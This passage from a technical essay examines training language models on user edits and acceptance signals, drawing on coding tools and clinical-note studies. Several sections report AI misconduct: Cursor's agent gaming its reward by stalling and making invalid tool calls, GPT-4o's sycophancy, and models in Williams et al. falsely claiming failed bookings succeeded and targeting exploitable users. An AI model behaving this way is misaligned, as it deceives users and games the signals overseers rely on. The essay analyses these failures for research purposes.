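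Text edits also differ from driving takeovers in their timing. After a takeover, the agent drives on from wherever the person left the car, so its later actions respond to the correction, and the person watches those too. But a user normally corrects a finished draft. Suppose the draft said, "The meeting is on Tuesday, so please send your slides by Monday evening," and the user changed only "Tuesday" to "Thursday." The model chose "Monday evening" to go with a Tuesday meeting. The user may have wanted the slides early, or may not have noticed that the deadline no longer made sense. Passing value back from "Monday evening" to "Thursday" would wrongly treat the deadline as a consequence of the correction.

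A developer could instead cut the text after "Thursday" and let the model continue, perhaps with "so please send your slides by Wednesday evening". This restores the order of events in a takeover, but no human has approved the new ending. Yakovleva and colleagues could continue generation after each correction because a known rule determined whether the new text was acceptable. There is no such rule for an email, so the user or an automatic judge would have to check the new ending.

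Inline coding tools are closer to driving, because the programmer accepts or changes a few lines and the next suggestion starts from the result. The order of those steps seems to matter for training. Copilot's next edit suggestions feature predicts a programmer's next change. GitHub first trained the model behind it on internal pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The model did worse than an untrained one and was reluctant to touch unfinished code. GitHub blamed the data, which showed only final versions, not the order of the edits or the ones programmers abandoned. The data also included almost no cases where the right action was to change nothing. Training on recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked better.

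### Learned critics

A critic is a network trained to estimate values, and it is the most direct replacement for PVP's Q-function. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two ways to train one from stored data. The Monte Carlo method fits the Q-value of each action to the reward that actually followed:

L_MC = ( Q(s_t, a_t) − G_t )²

G_t is the sum of rewards from step t onward, with later rewards discounted. If the reward is 1 for a draft that the user leaves alone and 0 for one that the user corrects, and there is no discount, every token's target is the reward for its draft. "The" therefore gets a 0 whenever the day is wrong. Averaged over many drafts, "The" settles at 0.27 in the meeting example because it appears before both right and wrong days, while "Tuesday" settles at 0. Value reaches words that nobody corrected, but only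 with enough drafts to average over.

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), from Snell and colleagues, adds the TD step. It trains Q toward the reward plus the value of the next state, and trains V with an expectile loss, which penalises V more for being below a Q-value than for being above it. Suppose the penalty for being below is nine times as large, and that where the model picks the day, "Thursday" has a Q of 0.9 in 30% of drafts and other days have a Q of 0 in the rest. An ordinary average would set V at 0.27, but the expectile loss sets it at about 0.71. The preceding word, "on", then gets a target of 0.71, so the error "Tuesday" lowers its value much less. The maximum in PVP's update has the same purpose, but ILQL uses only tokens that appear in the log.

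Both methods then make tokens with higher Q-values more likely. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), a study of training code models on stored data, notes that Snell and colleagues saw instability in this step, when they extracted a policy from the value estimates during generation. The study trained the policy directly instead, partly because the causes of instability are hard to find when the policy exists only implicitly. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* cites the substantial overhead of a critic as another reason not to use one for language models.

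Training critics, or value functions, on this kind of data remains an open project. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports matching or beating a standard reinforcement learning method on competition mathematics and code while reusing older samples. It lists as future work using human data and training value functions on older samples to improve credit assignment. A checker can often supply the reward in tasks such as mathematics and code, but with an edit log the reward would have to be inferred from the user leaving text unchanged.

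### Accepted and rejected suggestions in coding tools

Developers of coding tools already train on unpaired approvals at a large scale. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model that predicts a programmer's next action and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

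0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on factors such as the suggestion's length. Under the simplified rule, a model that had to guess one of five weekdays would do better to leave a blank, which is an option that neither DPO nor SFT learns from a log of filled-in guesses.

Cursor, the company behind the tool, considered using a simple critic. According to Jain, a 2022 analysis found that Copilot used a small model with 11 inputs to decide whether to show a suggestion, probably by predicting acceptance. Cursor chose instead to change the suggestions themselves, using a policy gradient, which makes actions that earned a high reward more likely and those that earned a low reward less likely. This method needs suggestions from the current model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects data on it within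 about two hours. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* is less strict about this, arguing that stored human code is close enough to what a pretrained model would write. An old edit log falls between these cases, because the model wrote the drafts but may have changed a lot since then.

The table shows reported changes from each tool's previous version. The last column multiplies the first two, assuming that both are relative changes.

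| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four releases, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones. This is a real improvement, but mostly in when to suggest nothing.

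GitHub used acceptance rates to compare models in these tests, but for training it had a large reasoning model grade suggestions against written criteria. It did so because SFT couldn't teach the model what makes a suggestion bad or make full use of the much larger amount of unlabelled code, and training on edits has the same problem. A grader can judge unlabelled code directly, without extending value from the labelled examples. GitHub is also interested in users' behaviour. An update to its data policy lists outputs that users accepted or modified among the data it may collect for training, and reports higher acceptance rates in several languages after using data from Microsoft employees.

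Rewards from users can also leave gaps that a model exploits, much like the takeover loophole in driving. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes training Cursor's coding agent on users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits the agent made, and code it didn't write couldn't be penalised. The agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and would have edited less and less if the developers hadn't changed the reward. The developers had also been discarding examples with invalid tool calls (commands to read a file, for instance), and the agent began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. In both cases, a missing label counted as zero, which was better than a likely penalty.

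After the repairs, tests with users found that 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the codebase and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small for so much data, and Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and needs large batches.

### Does silence mean approval?

PVP treats the absence of a takeover as a sign that the agent's action was acceptable. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion system that does the opposite, recording a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The systems interpret inaction differently because the car carries on with the agent's action when the person does nothing, while the suggested code disappears.

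A drafted reply falls between the two. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 healthcare professionals in New York, whose software drafted a reply to every patient message. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and 80% of the messages received no response. A log that stored every unchanged draft as an empty edit would therefore include many replies that nobody sent. The developer needs to know, at minimum, whether the user sent each draft.

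People may send a draft without reading it carefully. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a simulated inbox. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains that 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors. According to Medical Economics, all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

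If those 13 to 15 failures apply to each error, 65% to 75% of physicians left it at least partly uncorrected, well above the share who left the draft untouched. Many must therefore have edited a draft without properly fixing its error. An edit in one place doesn't prove that the user checked the rest, so the words that survive in an edited draft are weaker evidence of the user's approval than they seem.

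Other measurements are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes produced by speech recognition. The type of error may explain part of the difference. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, while *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that a fluent note can lead people to check it too lightly to find its mistakes. *For the record* adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

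People also differ a lot in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use AI note-taking tools, 41% said they correct nearly all of the generated documentation and 16% said they correct 10% of it or less. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that an untouched note from the first group is much stronger evidence that the text needed no correction than one from the second.

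A missing correction is better evidence that an output is right when people miss fewer errors and the model makes fewer. The table gives the share of uncorrected weekdays that are right, assuming that users never change a correct one. The 40% row is close to the rate at which physicians left faulty drafts untouched, and the 70% row is close to the rate at which errors survived in any draft.

| Chance that the user leaves a wrong day | Model right 30% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
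|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 52% | 96% |
| 70% | 38% | 93% |

Here, a lack of corrections always makes a draft more likely to be right, but with a weak model and a hurried reader, an uncorrected draft still has close to a 50% chance of being right. Labelling every uncorrected word +1 would be far too confident. With a strong model, most uncorrected drafts are right, mainly because most of the model's drafts are right anyway.

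The driving experiments worked under much better conditions. Peng and colleagues assume that the supervisor is attentive throughout training. To make this easier, they removed random variation from the agent's actions, because supervisors found the jitter exhausting to monitor. A version that kept the randomness succeeded in 20% of CARLA tests, compared with 73% for the standard version.

A driver also gets repeated chances to notice a problem. If a car drifts for ten steps and the driver has a 40% chance of missing the drift at each one, the chance of missing it every time is about 1 in 10,000, assuming the lapses are independent. Real lapses aren't, so the true figure would be higher. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people respond more to stalled progress than to single actions, so their silence indicates approval of a stretch of behaviour rather than of each step in it. Someone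 checking an email may have only one chance to notice that it gives the wrong day, and the consequence, such as a colleague turning up on that day, won't appear in the log.

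## Do edits show what people want?

In the version of the meeting example where the user knew the day but the prompt didn't give it, the user was right to change "Tuesday" to "Thursday". But a model trained on that edit learns to name a day even when the prompt doesn't give one.

The damage is easier to see if the model starts out behaving sensibly. Suppose it writes "The meeting is on ___ at 3 pm" and users fill in the day. Every edited email then names a day, so SFT trains the model to guess instead of leaving a gap. DPO does the same, because the email with a day is always preferred to the one with a gap. The drafts become less trustworthy even though every edit was correct.

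### What clinicians knew and the model didn't

Jeong and colleagues studied this problem with Abridge AI, a medical-scribing company. They looked at the clinician's assessment and plan in the notes from 30,000 encounters, which took place between 2023 and 2026 and covered more than 50 specialties at several American institutions.

A language model split each correction into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each have a single intention. It flagged 57% of the notes as containing an ungrounded edit. One researcher checked a random 20 encounters and confirmed 80%, and 0.57 × 0.80 gives the estimate of just over 45%. With so few encounters checked, the true share could plausibly be from a third to a half. The calculation also leaves out any ungrounded edits that the model failed to flag.

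The classification makes three distinctions. Clinical edits change the medical content of a note, while non-clinical edits change only its format or style. Clinical edits can be grounded or ungrounded. An edit is global if most clinicians would make it and personal if it reflects local habits, such as writing "y.o." for "year old". Most non-clinical edits are personal, but a clinical edit can be too, for example when a cautious doctor softens a diagnosis that a colleague would state outright.

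### Training on raw and filtered edits

Clinicians' edits to AI drafts aren't publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly synthetic dataset from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. For each hospital stay, a small language model drafted a summary from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited the draft to match the summary a clinician had written for that stay, changing first the medical content and then the style. The dataset covers 5,821 stays and includes drafts from three models. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable.

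These edits are much more extensive than changing a weekday. Editing lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, and a busy clinician might not triple the length of a summary. About 28% of the atomic edits to Llama's drafts were ungrounded, though some may only look ungrounded because MIMIC-III doesn't contain everything the clinicians could see.

To filter the edits, GPT-5.5 read the draft, the edited text and all the earlier notes, then tagged each atomic edit. The grounding filter undid the ungrounded edits, and a stricter filter also undid the personal ones.

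Jeong and colleagues then trained each model with SFT. The table gives two of their measures for Gemma and Qwen. Overlap is the MEDCON score, which compares the medical terms in the model's summary with those in the clinician's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy is a rating from 1 to 5 of how factually correct the summary is, given the earlier notes.

| Edits used for SFT | Gemma, overlap | Gemma, accuracy | Qwen, overlap | Qwen, accuracy |
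|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.229 | 2.32 | 0.253 | 3.39 |
| All | 0.359 | 2.14 | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| Half the ungrounded edits undone | – | – | 0.372 | 2.40 |
| All ungrounded edits undone | 0.355 | 3.16 | 0.371 | 3.32 |
| The same, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the filter | 0.357 | 2.68 | 0.373 | 2.85 |

Training on raw edits made the summaries more like a clinician's but less faithful to the patient's records. This also happened with Llama, whose overlap with the clinician's summaries rose from 0.290 to 0.363 while its accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. Undoing the edits that the records didn't support kept nearly all of the gain in overlap, brought Qwen's accuracy back almost to where it started, and raised Gemma's well above its starting level.

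The overlap scores may slightly understate the filter's drawbacks. Before computing them, the researchers deleted every claim in the clinicians' summaries that reviewers had found unsupported by the earlier notes. An invented lab result therefore couldn't raise the score, and filtering such results out of the training data couldn't lower it much. This is a sensible way to grade a model that can see only the notes, but a developer who compared the model's output with the clinicians' full summaries might conclude that the filter made the model worse.

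Longer summaries have more room for mistakes, but length doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. After training on filtered edits, Qwen wrote 220 words on average, twice as many as before, with almost the same accuracy. The simulated editing isn't the main cause either, because training on the clinicians' own summaries also made all three models less faithful to the records. That would be expected if the cause is that clinicians know things that aren't in the notes.

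Eight nurse practitioners compared the trained models' summaries with the original models' summaries for 10 hospital stays. They judged only how well the earlier notes supported each summary.

| Edits used for SFT | Better supported than the original | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits undone | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits undone | 5 | 1 | 4 |

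Ten stays are too few to rank the two filters, but the result for raw edits agrees with the automatic scores. The automatic results are somewhat circular because GPT-5.5 wrote the edits and then decided which to undo. The Opus filter is a partial check on this. It recovered less accuracy, which suggests that some of the benefit depends on the particular filter, but it still did far better than no filter.

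GPT-5.5's tags matched clinicians' judgements of groundedness in 75% to 80% of cases, depending on the source of the drafts. For personal edits, they matched in only 13 of 25 cases. About half the edits in that sample had been tagged as personal, so random tagging would have matched about as often. The nurse practitioners themselves agreed with one another on 16 of the 25. For Qwen and Llama, the stricter filter produced the summaries best supported by the notes, but with a smaller gain in resemblance to the clinicians' summaries, so some of the edits it removed as matters of taste were probably useful.

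### What DPO might do with the same edits

Jeong and colleagues tested only SFT. With DPO, ungrounded edits could do more harm, because of what happens to the drafts that nobody changes.

Suppose clinicians edit 30% of the model's drafts to add a lab result that the model can't see, and leave the other 70% unchanged. SFT uses both the edited and the unchanged summaries, so at worst the model learns to invent a lab result in about 30% of its summaries. DPO learns nothing from the unchanged drafts. In every remaining pair, the preferred summary is the one with the lab result, so nothing in the data limits the model to inventing results 30% of the time. The heavy edits in this dataset would add a second problem. The preferred text is usually longer too, so DPO could teach the model to favor length for its own sake.

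The filter also produces a third text, which is the clinician's version without the ungrounded additions. With DPO, but not SFT, a developer could train the model to prefer this text to the full edit, which would directly teach it not to invent lab results. This would mark a clinician's true statement as the worse choice, but the label would be right for the model, because a model that wrote the same statement would be guessing.

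Later rounds of editing might help either method. If the model began to invent lab results, and clinicians noticed and deleted them, the new pairs would favour leaving them out.

### Taste, haste and the draft's own wording

Personal taste, like private knowledge, can make an edit misleading, but whether it does depends on who will use the trained model. A doctor's edit from "year old" to "y.o." is useful for training a model that only that doctor will use. If a whole hospital shares the model, the edit conflicts with those of colleagues who prefer "year old". Misra and colleagues likewise say that a log should come from one user for personalisation and from many for general preferences.

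Haste mainly causes people to skip edits. This may be partly why the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox left so many errors uncorrected. That experiment doesn't separate haste from misplaced trust in the software, but the log looks the same in either case. Misra and colleagues simulate weak users who choose what to fix at random, but a person in a hurry probably fixes whatever is quickest or most visible, which would make the log biased as well as incomplete.

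The draft can also influence the final wording. Suppose a user writing from scratch would end 70% of emails with "Regards" and 30% with "Best". The model always writes "Best", and the user changes it in one email out of five, so 80% of the final emails end with "Best". SFT would learn that 80% rate, which reflects the model's habit more than the user's. DPO would train only on the changes, which all go from "Best" to "Regards", so it would push toward "Regards" with nothing to stop it at the user's 70%.

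The physicians' replies also suggest that drafts influence content. Several physicians approved messages containing errors they would be unlikely to have made when writing from scratch. Training a model on such messages as edited text partly trains it on its own mistakes, which a physician appears to have approved.

The clinical experiment leaves out both effects. Its simulated clinician was never in a hurry, and the second editing step replaced the draft's style with the clinician's own. Jeong and colleagues don't claim that their edits reproduce what clinicians do under real working conditions. The successful filtering therefore concerns private knowledge, and gives little evidence about haste or about wording that the user let stand.

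### What edit distance rewards

Several methods in earlier sections try to reduce edit distance, on the theory that a better draft needs fewer changes. Gao and colleagues treat edit distance as a measure of the user's time and effort. It measures typing reasonably well but is a poor guide to how much a mistake matters.

Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" to correct the day of a meeting adds only 1 to the edit distance. In Gao and colleagues' summarising task, summaries from a system that learned nothing needed about 241 tokens of editing each, nearly all of it to change the style. A 1% improvement in style would therefore save more than two tokens per summary, which is more than getting the day right would save. Misra and colleagues' theory works with any measure of distance, so a developer could give factual changes more weight, but someone would first have to identify them.

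The private-day example shows a more serious problem. Suppose filling in a gap and correcting a wrong day each take one edit, and the model's guess is right one time in five.

| What the model writes | Mistakes the user misses | Average edits per email | Emails sent with the wrong day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap | – | 1.00 | 0% |
| A guess | None | 0.80 | 0% |
| A guess | 40% | 0.48 | 32% |
| A guess | 70% | 0.24 | 56% |

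Guessing leads to less editing than leaving a gap, even when the user catches every mistake. When users read less carefully, they correct fewer wrong guesses, so the amount of editing falls further and more emails go out with mistakes. A model trained to minimise edits would learn to guess, and its average edit distance would fall steadily, which would look like improvement.

The model could also reduce edits without improving the draft. It could write "later this week", which is vague enough that many users would leave it unchanged. It could omit a paragraph that the user would have liked but wouldn't bother to add. It could also produce a draft so bad that the user discards it and starts again in another window, which would be recorded as no edits if the log doesn't track discarded drafts.

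Code completion has already had a similar problem. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company built the original Copilot to maximise acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Mozannar et al. (2023) had also found that using acceptance as the reward could rank partial completions above complete segments of code. GitHub now also reports how many accepted characters programmers keep. This measure gives more credit to longer suggestions if programmers keep them, but it counts every character equally, however important.

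A system can score well on either acceptance or edit distance by attempting less, as Cursor's coding agent did when it asked questions to put off risky edits.

### Evidence from training on users' approval

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a deployed product is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update within days.

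The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm the ratings did by themselves. A thumbs-up records whether the user liked an answer, while an edit is made to text the user is about to use. Flattery should therefore be less of a problem in an email to a colleague. It could still get into a cover letter or a self-assessment, where the user may leave in an inflated account of their achievements.

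Before OpenAI launched the update, its tests on a small number of users had gone well, and only some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company launched it because users seemed to like it. A team that judged its writing assistant by edit distance could easily make the same decision, because it would count text that users don't mind leaving alone as a success.

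Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the process under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used KTO, the method for unpaired approvals, to train Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings.

In one setting, the model tried to book a flight or something similar for the user, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and some of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. It learned to do so. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the model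 learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else.

These users were language models instructed to give exploitable feedback, so the experiment can't show how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues argue only that a small minority might, and that a small minority is enough to cause the problem. They also expect the problem to arise with any training method, because it comes from the feedback.

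The booking example applies fairly well to edits, because people can correct only the errors they detect. If a draft says "I have checked the figures against last year's report", a user who doesn't check them will leave the sentence in even if it is false, and it will count as a good sentence in the log. Most text in an email is easier to verify than a hidden booking, so the problem should be smaller.

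How the model learns from the edits also affects the risk. A model trained once on a fixed log can pick up bad habits from it, as the models in the clinical study did, but it has little chance to discover new ones because it can't test which new sentences users leave unedited. The risk is greater with reinforcement learning against predicted edit distance, or when a product keeps collecting feedback on its latest model and retraining. The therapy result suggests that such a model might even learn to guess the meeting day only for users who seem unlikely to check it.

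### Can a stake in the result, or a filter, recover the signal?

Misra and colleagues defend edits by arguing that users have a stake in the outcome. This is a good reason to expect careful edits when mistakes are obvious and soon affect the user. It is a weaker reason when mistakes harm someone else, such as a patient, or when nobody discovers them. The argument doesn't address the problem of private knowledge, because the user who typed "Thursday" was already careful and correct.

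The best remedy for private knowledge may be to give the model access to more of it. Misra and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both describe assistants with access to the user's calendar. If the calendar lists the meeting on Thursday, the same edit becomes grounded, and training on it teaches the model to check the calendar. The log then has to store everything the model had access to when it wrote the draft. If it stores only the typed prompt, grounded edits will look ungrounded, as some may have in MIMIC-III.

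Where the information really is unavailable, the clinical study gives good evidence that filtering works. Even an imperfect filter helps, since Qwen's accuracy rose steadily as the researchers undid more of the ungrounded edits. Williams and colleagues had less success using language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation that the judges missed. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, yet it improved the models' scores on safety tests.

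These results are compatible. Jeong and colleagues filtered a fixed log once, so the model had no chance to learn what the filter overlooked. Williams and colleagues had their models generate new conversations in every round, then trained them on whatever passed the judges and pleased the user. A developer who retrains on filtered edits every week would be closer to the situation Williams and colleagues studied, and would need to check regularly that the filter still catches ungrounded text.

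The other way to recover the signal is to infer the reason for an edit. A system like CIPHER could learn from the Thursday edit to leave the day blank when no message states it. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a preference may depend on information outside the context, and that users may make edits that don't fit their own preferences. A model prompted to explain such an edit will probably still give a reason.

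Filtering and inference can discard or reinterpret a misleading edit, but they can't help when there is no edit, as when a user overlooks a wrong day in the draft or keeps a phrase only because it was already there. To find those cases, a developer has to have someone without a deadline check a sample of the unedited drafts against the information the model was given.
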